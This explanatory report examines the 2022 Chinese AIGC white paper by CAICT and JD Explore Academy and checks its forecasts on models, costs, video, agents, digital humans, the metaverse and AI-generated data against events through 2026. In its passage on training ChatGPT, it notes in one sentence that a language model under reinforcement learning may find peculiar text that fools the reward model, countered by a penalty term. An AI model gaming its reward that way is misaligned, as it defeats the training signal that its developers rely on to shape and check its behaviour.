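# The 2022 AIGC White Paper by CAICT and JD Explore Academy, and How Its Forecasts Held Up

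## What is the white paper, and who wrote it?

CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书* (2022), in English the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, is a Chinese survey of what is known in English as generative AI, or software that produces text, images, sound and video. CAICT is a research institute under a Chinese ministry, and JD Explore Academy is the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. They published the paper in September 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such software familiar to the general public. Its 54 pages cover the field's history, technology, commercial uses, and legal and regulatory problems, along with the two institutes' forecasts. The paper is of interest today because those forecasts were made just before the field changed and can now be checked against four years of events.

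### The two authors

CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*, a short profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, mentions CAICT's frequent white papers on technical standards and emerging technologies. The profile puts "think tank" in quotation marks, presumably because an institute inside a ministry is not independent of it.

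A white paper of this kind is a reference work for officials and companies. It surveys a technology, collects examples of its use and often gives advice. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022), published that April, covers AI as a whole in a similar way, with parts on technical breakthroughs, practical uses and governance. CAICT publishes many white papers. Its *Collection of 2023 white papers* lists titles on 5G, broadband, digital governance, Web3 and low-carbon development for December 2023 alone. The AIGC paper is numbered 202212, which suggests that it was the twelfth of its year.

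The white paper is probably best read as advice from people close to the ministry. It is good evidence of the ideas circulating among officials in 2022, but weak evidence of what they had decided. The preface opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping, and the text keeps close to the national five-year plan. But the two institutes hold the copyright, ask readers to correct their mistakes, and address their recommendations to government departments as suggestions from outside.

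JD.com announced JD Explore Academy, the white paper's second author, at a company conference in Beijing on 25 November 2020. China Banking News reported that the academy would research six fields, including AI, quantum computing and data science, and planned to hire at least three leading scientists in each within three years. In 2021, JD.com introduced the computer-vision researcher Dacheng Tao as director in a post titled *Top AI Scholar Heads JD Explore Academy*. His task was to explore AI applications that might drive the company's business. The academy therefore had a commercial interest in some of the uses the white paper recommends.

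The figure credits list CAICT as the source of the historical timeline and the map of applications, and the academy as the source of the diagram of technical capabilities and some sample images, which may reflect how they divided the work. The two had worked together on a 2021 white paper about trustworthy AI.

### A launch among metaverse companies

The white paper was launched at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which ran from 1 to 3 September 2022. China Daily's *WAIC 2022 to be held in Shanghai in September* (2022) gives the official theme as "Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse". TechNode (2022), a news site on Chinese technology, reported a heavy focus on the metaverse, a persistent, shared, immersive virtual world that many companies then expected to be the next form of the internet. Wang's *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022)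 reports that Jin Zhuanglong, head of the ministry to which CAICT belongs, spoke at the opening by video.

Evidence for the launch itself is second-hand. It comes from a brief ChainCatcher item, *Nearly 200 organizations, including Huawei, Baidu, and Qualcomm, have joined*, which credits the newspaper Daily Economic News. The item places the release at a forum on the industrial metaverse but doesn't give the day. It also reports that CAICT began to organise a Virtual Reality and Metaverse Industry Alliance at the forum, and that the alliance had already attracted nearly 200 members. JD's own account of the conference, *JD Cloud Aims to Accelerate Industrial AI* (Liu, 2022), mentions the company's "Industrial Metaverse" concept but not the white paper.

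CAICT and JD Explore Academy thought demand for digital content was growing partly because platform companies such as Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance were moving towards the metaverse, and they expected AIGC to create things to see and do there. This helps explain why so much of the paper concerns virtual shops and virtual people, which may surprise readers used to chatbots.

### What the paper means by AIGC

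CAICT and JD Explore Academy found no agreed definition of AIGC. In Chinese industry and universities, the term usually meant a new, automatic way of producing content, the successor to professionally generated content (PGC) and user-generated content (UGC). PGC is the work of trained people, such as a studio's film or a newspaper's article, and UGC is what ordinary people make and post online. The institutes cited Wikipedia's entry on synthetic media for the nearest international term. They defined AIGC as at once a class of content, a way of producing content, and a set of technologies for producing it automatically. The white paper deals mainly with the technologies.

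The white paper's use of "AIGC" is broader than the usual English sense of "generative AI". It includes speech transcription, subtitling, the restoration of old films and the 3D modelling of retail products, and in one passage the institutes describe generative AI as only one of the tools of AIGC. A forecast that "AIGC" will spread through an industry is therefore easier to meet than a forecast about systems that compose new work.

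Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, had already used the sequence from PGC through UGC to AIGC on 21 July 2022, according to *李彦宏:未来十年,AIGC将颠覆内容生产行业* (Lin, 2022), and the institutes do not present it as their own invention. Li foresaw three phases, in which AI would first assist human creators, then collaborate with them in the form of virtual people, and finally create original work alone. The white paper has a simpler version of the same idea, which distinguishes assisted generation, where AI helps a human creator, from autonomous generation, where the output needs no human work before release. Li also gave a period of ten years for the upheaval in content production, while the white paper gives no period.

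The institutes base the sequence on an economic argument about supply. They reason that digital content depends on imagination, knowledge and manufacturing capacity, and that human manufacturing capacity is what runs short as demand grows. AI can take over the mechanical labour at a low cost per additional item. In their view, AIGC therefore offers volume first and originality later.

#### Three stages of history

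In the white paper's history of AIGC, the first stage runs from the 1950s to the mid-1990s and consists of small experiments. Its landmarks include the *Illiac Suite* (1957), a string quartet that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson composed with a computer, and ELIZA (1966), a conversation program that picked out keywords and rearranged them into replies. In the mid-1980s IBM built Tangora, a voice-controlled typewriter that could handle about 20,000 words. Governments then cut their spending on AI because the systems cost a great deal and earned little.

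The second stage, up to the mid-2010s, brought faster processors, large amounts of data from the internet, and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Weak algorithms still limited creative work. The third stage starts in 2014 with the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks. One produces imitations and the other tries to tell them from real data, and this competition improves the imitations. The stage ends with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that draws a picture from a short description.

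The examples from this last stage are mostly pictures and video. The only literary work is a 2017 book of poems by Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice. The technical chapter has a section on language models, the line of work that led to ChatGPT, but the white paper names OpenAI's GPT-3 only once, in a passage on film scripts, when discussing a short film by students.

The history in the white paper appears to misdate *1 the Road*, a novel that Ross Goodwin's computer system wrote from what it recorded on a car journey. The institutes place it in 2007, but Goodwin made the journey in 2017. Correcting the date moves the book from the second stage of the history to the third, which leaves the second without any example of creative writing. The mistake doesn't affect the forecasts, but it helps trace who read the paper.

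#### Three capabilities

CAICT and JD Explore Academy sort what AIGC can do under three headings:

- **Content twinning** makes a digital version of something real, and repairs it or converts it to another medium where necessary. Software can, for instance, combine many people's photographs of a street into one 3D scene and filter out the passers-by and the weather.
- **Content editing** changes digital material after the software has worked out its separate components. In a simulator for self-driving cars, an engineer can alter the traffic and weather on the same stretch of road.
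- **Content creation** produces something new, either by imitating a body of existing work or by combining concepts. The example for concepts is a picture of a chair made of avocado.

Each capability builds on the one before. The stated aim of the third is a creative ability similar to a human's, or greater.

#### The five chapters

The first chapter covers the history and definitions. The second, the longest at about 19 pages, covers the technology, mainly large models and multimodal models. Large models are very large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Multimodal models relate or convert between kinds of data, such as text and images. The third chapter describes uses in the media, e-commerce, film and entertainment, with short notes on education, finance, medicine and industry. Digital humans, computer-generated figures that speak and move like people,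 appear throughout the chapter as newsreaders, sales hosts and pop idols.

The short fourth chapter covers problems: flawed algorithms, companies that review content poorly, unsettled copyright, and convincing fakes. The fifth begins with recommendations to government, industry, companies and the public. These refer to draft Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", the legal term for making or altering text, images, sound or video with AI. The outlook takes up the last six or seven pages.

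### Who read it

English readers know the paper mainly through a partial translation from CSIS, CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper [Excerpt]*, which begins at the third chapter. The translation's introduction describes the paper as being about the consumer experience in shopping, film and news. That description fits the third chapter, but the full Chinese original devotes more space to neural networks than to any industry.

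In China, the white paper's wording spread more widely than its name. Wuhan University Library's *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）主题论文分析* (2024), a study of the academic literature on AIGC, opens with most of a sentence from the white paper's preface, nearly word for word and without credit. According to the white paper's copyright page, anyone who uses its text should name the source.

The resemblance is more extensive in an English-language survey from Jinan University in Guangzhou, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Generated Content (AIGC)*. It has the same three stages with many of the same examples, the same three capabilities, and the same division of creation into imitation and concepts. The white paper appears in none of its 116 references and none of its footnotes. Two details make coincidence hard to believe:

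- Wu and colleagues place *1 the Road* before Microsoft's demonstration of automatic interpreting, which the white paper dates to 2012. That order makes sense only with the mistaken date of 2007.
- They write that AIGC "has taken the lead" in media, e-commerce, film and entertainment, industries with "rich content demand". CAICT and JD Explore Academy had written almost the same sentence as a forecast: AIGC *might* be first to achieve major development there.

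Wu and colleagues may have taken the material from an intermediate text, but it most likely originated in the white paper. In the second case, a prediction was restated as fact within a year, with no new evidence given.

Publication counts cannot show whether the white paper had this sort of influence. Wuhan University Library found 335 Chinese papers on AIGC in the CNKI database for 2022 and 3,188 for 2023, after three years without marked growth. The librarians connect the jump with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The keywords support that explanation, since Chinese research from 2023 onwards clusters around ChatGPT and generative AI.

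### How to score its claims

Much of the white paper is not prediction at all, and a fair test has to begin by sorting its statements.

| Kind of statement | Example from the white paper | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of 2022 | Finance, media, entertainment and e-commerce already use AIGC widely | Background; earns no credit as foresight |
| Forecast | AIGC will go from mainly assisted to mainly autonomous generation | Gets a verdict |
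| Recommendation | Companies should label generated content | Compare with later law and practice |
| Borrowed figure | AI will generate 10% of all data by 2025 | Gets a verdict, but the credit or blame is shared with the original forecaster |

The two borrowed figures come from Gartner, an American research and consulting firm. One is the figure in the table, up from under 1%, and the other is a forecast that generative AI would discover more than 30% of drugs and materials by 2025. They are the only dated forecasts in the outlook. Elsewhere, CAICT and JD Explore Academy write that something "will" happen or "is expected to", without giving a date or probability. Strictly, an undated forecast can never fail, because its supporters can always ask for more time. This report judges those forecasts as of December 2026, a deadline the institutes did not choose, and a verdict against them means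 that what they forecast had not happened by then.

A second difficulty is loose wording. For example, the forecast about autonomous generation varies in strength. The AIGC White Paper predicts in one place that AIGC will shift towards mainly autonomous output, and in another that it will create entirely independently, without relying on PGC or UGC. A third passage predicts that its work in painting, composing, singing, scriptwriting and design will reach human level and go to market without human improvement. The first version could come true while the other two fail, so it has to be clear which version each verdict concerns.

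There are four verdicts. A forecast is *borne out* if, by December 2026, events matched what an ordinary reader in 2022 would have taken it to mean. It is *partly borne out* if events matched only one part of it or a weaker version, or if the result came about in a clearly different way. It is *not borne out* if the predicted change had not arrived beyond trials and isolated cases. A forecast that was borne out still deserves little credit if the trend was already plain in 2022, as with the expectation that image generators would improve.

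The fourth verdict, *untestable*, is for claims that are too vague to check against any observable result, or on which nobody has collected usable data. A clear example is the outlook's passage on smell, touch and taste, where the institutes suggest that AI may one day create a flavour beyond sour, sweet, bitter and hot.

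## How did it expect the technology to develop, and what happened?

The white paper makes its technical forecasts in the second and fourth chapters and the outlook. The two institutes were broadly right to expect a move towards large models that handle several kinds of data, but their main error was in what they forecast for text.

### Large multimodal models

The institutes expected large vision models to let a system perceive the world, large language models to let it grasp abstract ideas and human knowledge, and large multimodal models to combine these abilities to create content. A multimodal model places a picture and its description close together in a shared mathematical space, so that software can match them and then turn one into the other. Their example is DALL-E 2 adding a corgi to a photograph of a room. It drew a lifelike dog on the sofa, but when it added one inside a picture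 frame on the wall, it matched the style of the picture.

The institutes expected very large multimodal models to lead the technology, and thought this was becoming the consensus view. They also saw such models as an important step towards general AI, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They reasoned that a system able to convert well between words and pictures must understand the physical world deeply, and might in time develop common sense.

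The forecast about leadership is *partly borne out*. The leading general models of 2026 are very large and accept images as well as text. But ChatGPT worked only with text when OpenAI released it, and gained image input later. In the institutes' scheme, language models handled understanding and multimodal models handled creation, but the breakthrough with the public came from a language model that did both.

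The claim about general AI can't be tested, because researchers do not agree on what would count as general AI or as a step towards it. Chinese experts were already arguing about this at a Tencent forum on 9 January 2023, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated as *The Future of AIGC & ChatGPT*. The computer scientist Xin Yao was unsure whether such systems form abstract concepts as people do, and Jun Yin of Tencent Games thought ChatGPT gave only an impression of understanding. The models have become much more general since then. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps, doing valuable work in software and science.

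### Text, and what ChatGPT added

In the chapter on problems, the institutes complain that companies had reached a bottleneck in language understanding. The companies often filled in templates, so their texts had the same structure and rarely sounded human.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The first chapter says deep learning completely broke the old limits of templates and formulas. The second praises Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT for breakthroughs in understanding and generating language, and lists captions, advertisements, book manuscripts and dialogue among the things a language model can write. That is the white paper's only mention of dialogue generation. Perhaps the complaint was about products on sale in China and the praise about research, or perhaps different people wrote the chapters.

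The complaint may well have been fair about 2022 products, but the view that this obstacle would hold back AIGC is *not borne out*, since ChatGPT removed it within three months. The outlook does not forecast a general-purpose chatbot.

ChatGPT did not need a new kind of neural network. GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor, kept the main framework of GPT-2, as Cao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of AI-Generated Content (AIGC)*, explain. OpenAI increased the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, and the training text from 38 to 570 gigabytes. A model of this type learns to continue a text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. OpenAI narrowed that gap by training on examples of instructions with good answers, and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cao and colleagues describe how the feedback works:

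1. People compare different answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
3. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

In the last step, the language model might discover peculiar text that fools the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

total reward = score from the reward model − λ × D

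Here D measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger λ keeps the model closer to ordinary language but limits how much it can improve.

OpenAI had described this method in its InstructGPT work in early 2022, so the institutes could have known of it. The white paper mentions reinforcement learning only in passing and never mentions human feedback.

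The other addition was a chat window, where anyone could ask a question and then a follow-up. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in about six weeks, compared with two and a half years for Instagram, according to *Generative AI's Act Two* (2023), an essay by the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

### Cost and efficiency

The institutes worried that the computation needed to train large models was growing exponentially for weak gains. By their account, training time, measured in days on a single V100 graphics processor, had risen from tens to several hundred thousand. They named efficiency as one of the main directions for future work.

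The white paper's example of progress was JD's own language model, Vega v1. In June 2022 it held first place on GLUE, a set of nine tests of English-language understanding, with a score of 91.3, against 91.2 for the runner-up and 87.1 for the human baseline. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives its size as 1.3 billion parameters, less than 1% of GPT-3's. The first and longer phase of training took about 20 days on 320 A100 processors.

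Part of the saving came from an easier training task. The usual method at the time hid some of the words and made the model guess them from the whole vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues instead moved 10% of the words within a sentence and replaced another 5% at random, and the model only had to decide whether each word was original, moved or replaced. This teaches a model a lot about language, but not how to write. Zhong and colleagues chose a design built for understanding because such designs dominated GLUE. GPT models learn to predict the next word, which Cao and colleagues consider more suitable for generating text. The contest that JD's researchers had won didn't test text generation, the ability that made ChatGPT popular.

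The limits of the GLUE benchmark may also help explain the talk of weak gains. The nine leading systems in Zhong and colleagues' comparison scored within one point of each other, all above the human baseline. When scores are this close to the maximum, even a much better model can score only slightly higher.

Chinese laboratories had practical reasons to care about efficiency too. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. After GPT-3, developers competed to build larger models, such as Huawei's PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, and Inspur's Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion. This competition slowed when DeepMind's Chinchilla showed that more training data could matter as much as a bigger model. Some laboratories also ran short of computing power. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped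 after 35.

The claim about weak gains is *not borne out*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These figures include the cost of serving customers as well as training. Capabilities have continued to rise with the spending. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and beat the earlier trend.

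The forecast that efficiency would become a main line of work is *borne out*. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

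That estimate is rough. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye think companies may charge a premium until rivals catch up, so part of the fall may reflect competition. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. All these figures are for the cost of using a model, while the institutes were writing about the cost of training one.

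In the same passage, the institutes predicted that training data and models would keep growing. Both did, but the institutes misjudged what the extra spending would achieve.

### Video and diffusion models

The institutes thought AI could already make portraits that passed for real photographs, but that video had far to go. Movement gives a model many more things to get right. They also thought AI fell short on 3D material and on scenes with many interacting parts. They expected progress on all of these but didn't say how fast.

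The white paper described AI-generated still images as convincing a few years before they were. In a survey by Epoch AI, listed in *Our latest work* (2026), US adults recognised images from early versions of Midjourney as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, hardly better than guessing.

Video did improve a great deal. In 2025, Google's Veo 3 could generate a clip of a few seconds, with matching speech and sound, from a written description. The forecast is *borne out*, but it was easy to make, because the lag and the progress were both visible in 2022. That May, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released CogVideo, which Ding and Xiao describe as the first open-source large text-to-video model. The white paper does not name it.

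A more serious omission is that the institutes don't explain diffusion models, the method behind the new image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a description. The institutes name diffusion models once, in a list of techniques, but explain the older method, generative adversarial networks, in some detail. They praise DALL-E 2 at length without mentioning that it is a diffusion model.

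The institutes also don't name Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. Timing probably explains this, since they checked the GLUE ranking in June and may have finished the chapter that summer. Chinese developers reacted quickly to the release, and Ding and Xiao date the first open-source Chinese version of Stable Diffusion to 31 October 2022.

### Many devices and many agents

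In their outlook, the institutes predicted that generation would move from local, centralised computing to large distributed systems. They meant both that the computation would be split across many machines, including "edge" devices close to the user, such as phones, and that many AI agents would create together.

The computing forecast is *partly borne out*. Developers divide the work of large models among thousands of processors, but they were already doing this in 2022, as the institutes' own examples, Google's Pathways and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, show. Physically, computing capacity has become more concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States. According to Epoch AI, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

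Personal devices did become more capable. According to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 findings, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. But these are small models that run entirely on one machine, while the institutes had imagined many devices sharing a single job.

The forecast about agents is also *partly borne out*, because agents became common but in a different form. The institutes expected networks of agents to cooperate and compete inside virtual worlds, simulating animal groups, social networks and cities. The agents that became common are language models with access to software tools, and they mostly do office work, research and programming. Some work in groups, as in the research tool that Anthropic introduced in 2025, where a lead agent divides a question among several others. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives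 an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, but most of those agents might never interact.

### From assisted to autonomous

The forecast about autonomy needs three verdicts, because the institutes made it in three strengths.

The mildest version of the forecast, a shift from mainly assisted to mainly autonomous generation, is *partly borne out*. Agents now complete long tasks alone, which they could not do in 2022, but people still set their goals and often check the results. Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and reported in November 2026 that none met the standard it sets for employees.

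The stronger version, fully independent creation, is *not borne out*. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and pictures, and people still decide what most of them should make. In Pekingnology's translation of the Tencent forum, Xin Yao warned that going further is risky because mistakes can build up and become permanent if new models train on the output of old ones.

The third version, human-level artistic work that needs no human improvement, is *partly borne out*. The Epoch AI survey suggests that many generated pictures could be published as they are, though a picture can pass as human work without being good. The survey did not cover music, scriptwriting or design.

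The forecast about smell, touch and taste still cannot be tested. The products in wide use in 2026 mainly handle words, sound, pictures and video.

### A forecast from the same month

Comparing the white paper with Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, an essay for start-up founders, helps show whether anyone could have foreseen what the institutes missed. The essay is dated 19 September 2022, according to a blog extract (2023).

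Sequoia Capital's forecast for text was much closer to what happened. It ranked text as the most advanced field and said models were already good at short and medium-length writing, mostly for first drafts. It also expected a large effect on programming, which the institutes hardly considered. It said diffusion models had cut costs, and it named Stable Diffusion. Outsiders could therefore see the state of language models in September 2022, and the institutes' complaint about templates was out of date when they published it.

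Sequoia Capital did not foresee ChatGPT either. It expected very popular applications, but the ones it listed were specialised tools for tasks such as advertising copy, design and games. Like the institutes, it thought drafts would gradually become good enough to use as final products. It had already invested in the field, which gave it a commercial interest in optimism, and its essay ends by inviting founders to get in touch.

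A year later, Sequoia Capital reviewed its forecasts. It had expected intern-level programming, Hollywood-quality video and natural-sounding speech to take nearly a decade, and now thought that estimate far too slow. Its revised view of video rested partly on an AI film festival and looks premature for 2023. The firm also admitted that it had not foreseen the shortage of graphics processors. Even well-informed enthusiasts, then, underestimated the speed of change, which makes the institutes' caution about video easier to excuse than their view of text.

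Yuntao Wang, deputy chief engineer of CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute, spoke at the Tencent forum six weeks after ChatGPT's release. He now included question-and-answer dialogue and chatbots among the uses of text generation. In Pekingnology's translation, he otherwise stays close to the white paper, naming the same four leading industries and several of the same films. But he describes major improvements in those industries as already achieved, while the white paper had said only that they might come. Wu and colleagues later made the same change in their survey.

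Wang still saw the metaverse as the main testing ground for generated content, and thought AI could supply the endless rules and material it would need. He was more perceptive about computing, warning that AIGC would strain processors, data storage and the coordination of hardware with software. He also expected the cost of intelligence to fall considerably, which would change the cost structure of production and daily life. Roodman and Bye's figures support the predicted fall in the cost of intelligence.

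## Which uses did it expect, and which arrived?

CAICT and JD Explore Academy thought AIGC might advance first in media, e-commerce, film and entertainment, which were already highly digital. They believed the pandemic had pushed demand for digital content beyond supply. The white paper's chapter on applications covers education, finance, medicine and manufacturing in little more than a page at the end.

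Most of the chapter is a catalogue of products that already existed. The examples for the four leading industries include:

- In media, a writing program at China's earthquake network finished and released its report within seven seconds of the 2017 Jiuzhaigou earthquake.
- In e-commerce, Alibaba opened a 3D home-furnishing store in 2021. The institutes put the average conversion rate of 3D shopping at 70%, nine times higher than the industry average.
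- In film, a restoration system from a state film studio and a university cut the time needed to repair an old film by three-quarters, and the cost by half.
- In entertainment, a 2019 People's Daily app put users' faces into portraits of China's 56 ethnic groups and produced more than 738 million pictures.

Some of these figures should be read with caution. A conversion rate normally means the share of visitors who buy something, and seven in ten would be extraordinarily high for any shop. The white paper neither defines the term nor cites a source.

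The forecast about the order of adoption is *partly borne out*. Online shops adopted generated content on a large scale, but the uses that spread fastest among the public were answering questions and helping with writing, which aren't specific to any industry.

For the other four industries, the institutes imagined historical figures talking to pupils on video, bank service staff with computer-generated faces, clearer medical scans, and engineering designs finished in minutes. They gave no scale or date for any forecast except Gartner's figure for drug discovery, so the rest are *untestable*.

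### Digital humans

The institutes treated digital humans as an important market in their own right. They expected development costs to fall sharply and digital humans to become common and more distinctive. For shops, they saw three advantages over human presenters: a digital host can work all night, may appeal to younger customers, and won't embarrass the brand with a scandal (a "public persona collapse" in the CSIS translation). L'Oréal and Philips already had digital hosts that went on air at midnight and stayed on for almost nine hours.

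JD later became a large supplier of such hosts. It gives its own figures in a company post, *The Future of Industry Marketing with JD.com's AI-Powered Solutions* (2023). Its figures also appear in press coverage of Singles' Day, the sales festival that ends on 11 November, including *JD.com Singles' Day sales hit record as user orders surge 40%* for 2025 and 中金在线's *JoyInside走入百万家庭生活，数字人链接10万商家生意* (2026), which reads like a company press release.

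| Period | Users, according to JD | Sales credited to digital humans, according to JD |
|---|---|---|
| Up to July 2023 | More than 4,000 livestream rooms | More than 800 million yuan |
| Singles' Day 2025 | More than 40,000 brands | More than 2.3 billion yuan |
| Singles' Day 2026 | More than 100,000 merchants | More than 1.8 billion yuan |

JD counted rooms, then brands, then merchants, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but use clearly grew. In October 2026, 东方财富网's *京东：今年以来商家数字人开播量同比增长340%* (2026) reported JD's claim that merchants' digital-human broadcasts had risen 340% in a year. Sales did not keep pace, and the festival figure was about a fifth lower in 2026 than in 2025.

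JD's 2026 digital hosts spent more than 14 million hours on air, and their sales work out to about 129 yuan an hour, or roughly $19. Chinese e-commerce sites sold 1.776 trillion yuan of goods and services during the festival, according to Yicai Global's *Double 11 Shopping Festival Ends With USD266 Billion in Sales* (2026), so JD's digital hosts made up about 0.1% of the total.

Such low sales can still be profitable if the host costs almost nothing. JD put the cost in 2025 at a tenth of a human presenter's. It also credited the hosts with more than 3.6 million orders in the early morning hours during the 2026 festival. The white paper had described this overnight use.

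Holding an audience is harder. JD promoted a group of five digital presenters in 2026 and reported that viewers of their first show stayed for five minutes on average, 650% longer than usual for digital-human broadcasts, which implies a usual stay of about 40 seconds. Fame seems to help more than technology. In June 2025, AI doubles of the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold 55 million yuan of goods in one broadcast, according to Baidu, which ran it. At JD's 2026 average rate, selling that much would take more than 400,000 hours.

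The forecast that digital humans would become cheap and common is *borne out*, at least in Chinese online retail, although the evidence comes almost entirely from companies that sell them. The economic effect of digital humans is small. Caixin Global's *E-commerce giants step up AI rollouts to boost sales* (2025) reports that analysts doubted whether AI would transform JD's growth, and that JD used AI mainly to improve efficiency.

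### The metaverse

The institutes called digital humans a necessary step towards a metaverse that would generate and renew itself without copying the real world, but they gave no date.

CAICT supplied dates 14 months later. In November 2023 it published *元宇宙白皮书* (2023), a white paper on the metaverse, together with the industry alliance whose formation it had announced at the forum in Shanghai. The timetable has three periods:

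1. Before 2030, companies prepare the ingredients, such as comfortable headsets, 3D video and the computing services behind them.
2. From 2030 to 2050, the metaverse grows quickly and reaches about a billion users.
3. After 2050, it becomes as widespread as the internet, and the digital and physical worlds merge seamlessly.

By this schedule, December 2026 still falls within the preparation period. CAICT and the alliance acknowledged that Meta's metaverse had attracted less than half the expected users in 2022 and that the company had lost more than $10 billion on it. They also reported the view that the idea of the metaverse was a marketing exercise by investors, cryptocurrency traders and game companies. They said the cost of producing 3D material had to fall at least tenfold, and listed ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney among the tools that might help.

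Government policy was more ambitious. The three-year plan *元宇宙产业创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* set a goal of three to five metaverse companies with global influence by 2025, and called for virtual malls and digital-human shopping guides. The shopping guides came into use, but mostly on ordinary phone screens.

The metaverse forecast is *not borne out*. The institutes expected shopping to become immersive, so online retail would have been a natural place for the metaverse to appear first. JD did release a shopping app for Apple's Vision Pro headset in 2024, which let customers place life-size 3D products in their homes. But Xinhua's *Beyond China's shopping festival* (2026) describes conversational shopping assistants and the sale of AI tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model, as what was new about AI at Singles' Day 2026. In January 2026 Meta began cutting about a tenth of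 the jobs in its metaverse division and moved money towards AI glasses.

### Music, scripts and short dramas

The evidence on pictures partly supports the forecast of human-level art that needs no human improvement. The evidence on music now does too.

Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all new uploads. In a survey it commissioned, 97% of 9,000 people failed to sort three tracks correctly into human and AI-made. About seven in eight would fail by guessing, so the result is less decisive than it sounds. Deezer had earlier estimated that such tracks made up about 0.5% of all streams, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, with software playing the songs to collect royalties. AI music has therefore reached the market without much human editing, but few people listen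 to it.

Chinese short dramas, which are serials made for phones with episodes of a few minutes, are a harder test because each one needs a script, pictures, voices and music that fit together. In July 2024 the video platform Kuaishou released *山海奇镜之劈波斩浪*, a fantasy serial with images from AI tools, including Kuaishou's own video model, Kling. A person directed it, and people developed the story and assembled the shots. Many of the AI-made comic dramas that followed in 2025 took their plots from existing web novels. In these productions AI replaced actors, sets and animators, but people still chose the story and decided what was good enough to show.

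The forecast about human-level art therefore remains *partly borne out*. It fits single pictures and songs much better than works with a plot.

### Gartner's 10% of all data

In a passage on making artificial training data for AI models, the AIGC White Paper used Gartner's forecast that generative AI would account for "10% of all data produced" by 2025. Gartner published the forecast in its October 2021 press release, *Gartner Identifies the Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2022*.

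Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as data. Measured in bytes, it failed by a huge margin. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), a report for the research firm IDC, predicted that the world would create, capture or copy 175 zettabytes in 2025. Ten percent of that is 17.5 zettabytes, or 17.5 billion terabytes. If every AI-generated item were a two-megabyte picture, reaching that amount would take almost nine quadrillion pictures, or nearly 3,000 a day for every person on Earth. If every item were a ten-megabyte video clip, each person would still need to make almost 600 a day.

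Counting web pages gives a different result. The software company Ahrefs (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, ran a detector on 900,000 pages that it first found in April 2025. About 74% contained some AI-generated text, but only 2.5% seemed to consist entirely of it. Gartner's forecast was therefore far too low if pages written partly by AI count, and far too high if only pages written entirely by AI do.

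For articles, the share is higher still. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite sampled 65,000 English-language articles and classified an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed most of its text to AI. By that measure, AI produced about half of new articles from late 2024 onwards. The sample left out much of the web. Detectors also make mistakes, but errors of a few percentage points would not bring the share down to 10%.

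The forecast is *partly borne out*. Gartner and the institutes applied it to all data, and it was wrong there, but it was too low for new writing on the web. Text takes up so little space that AI could write half of it without noticeably changing the total number of bytes.

### Gartner's 30% of drugs and materials

The white paper left out the word "new" when it shortened Gartner's other forecast for 2025. Gartner's version, repeated in *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), refers to *new* drugs and materials "systematically discovered" with generative AI, up from zero. Without "new", the forecast would also cover existing drugs and materials.

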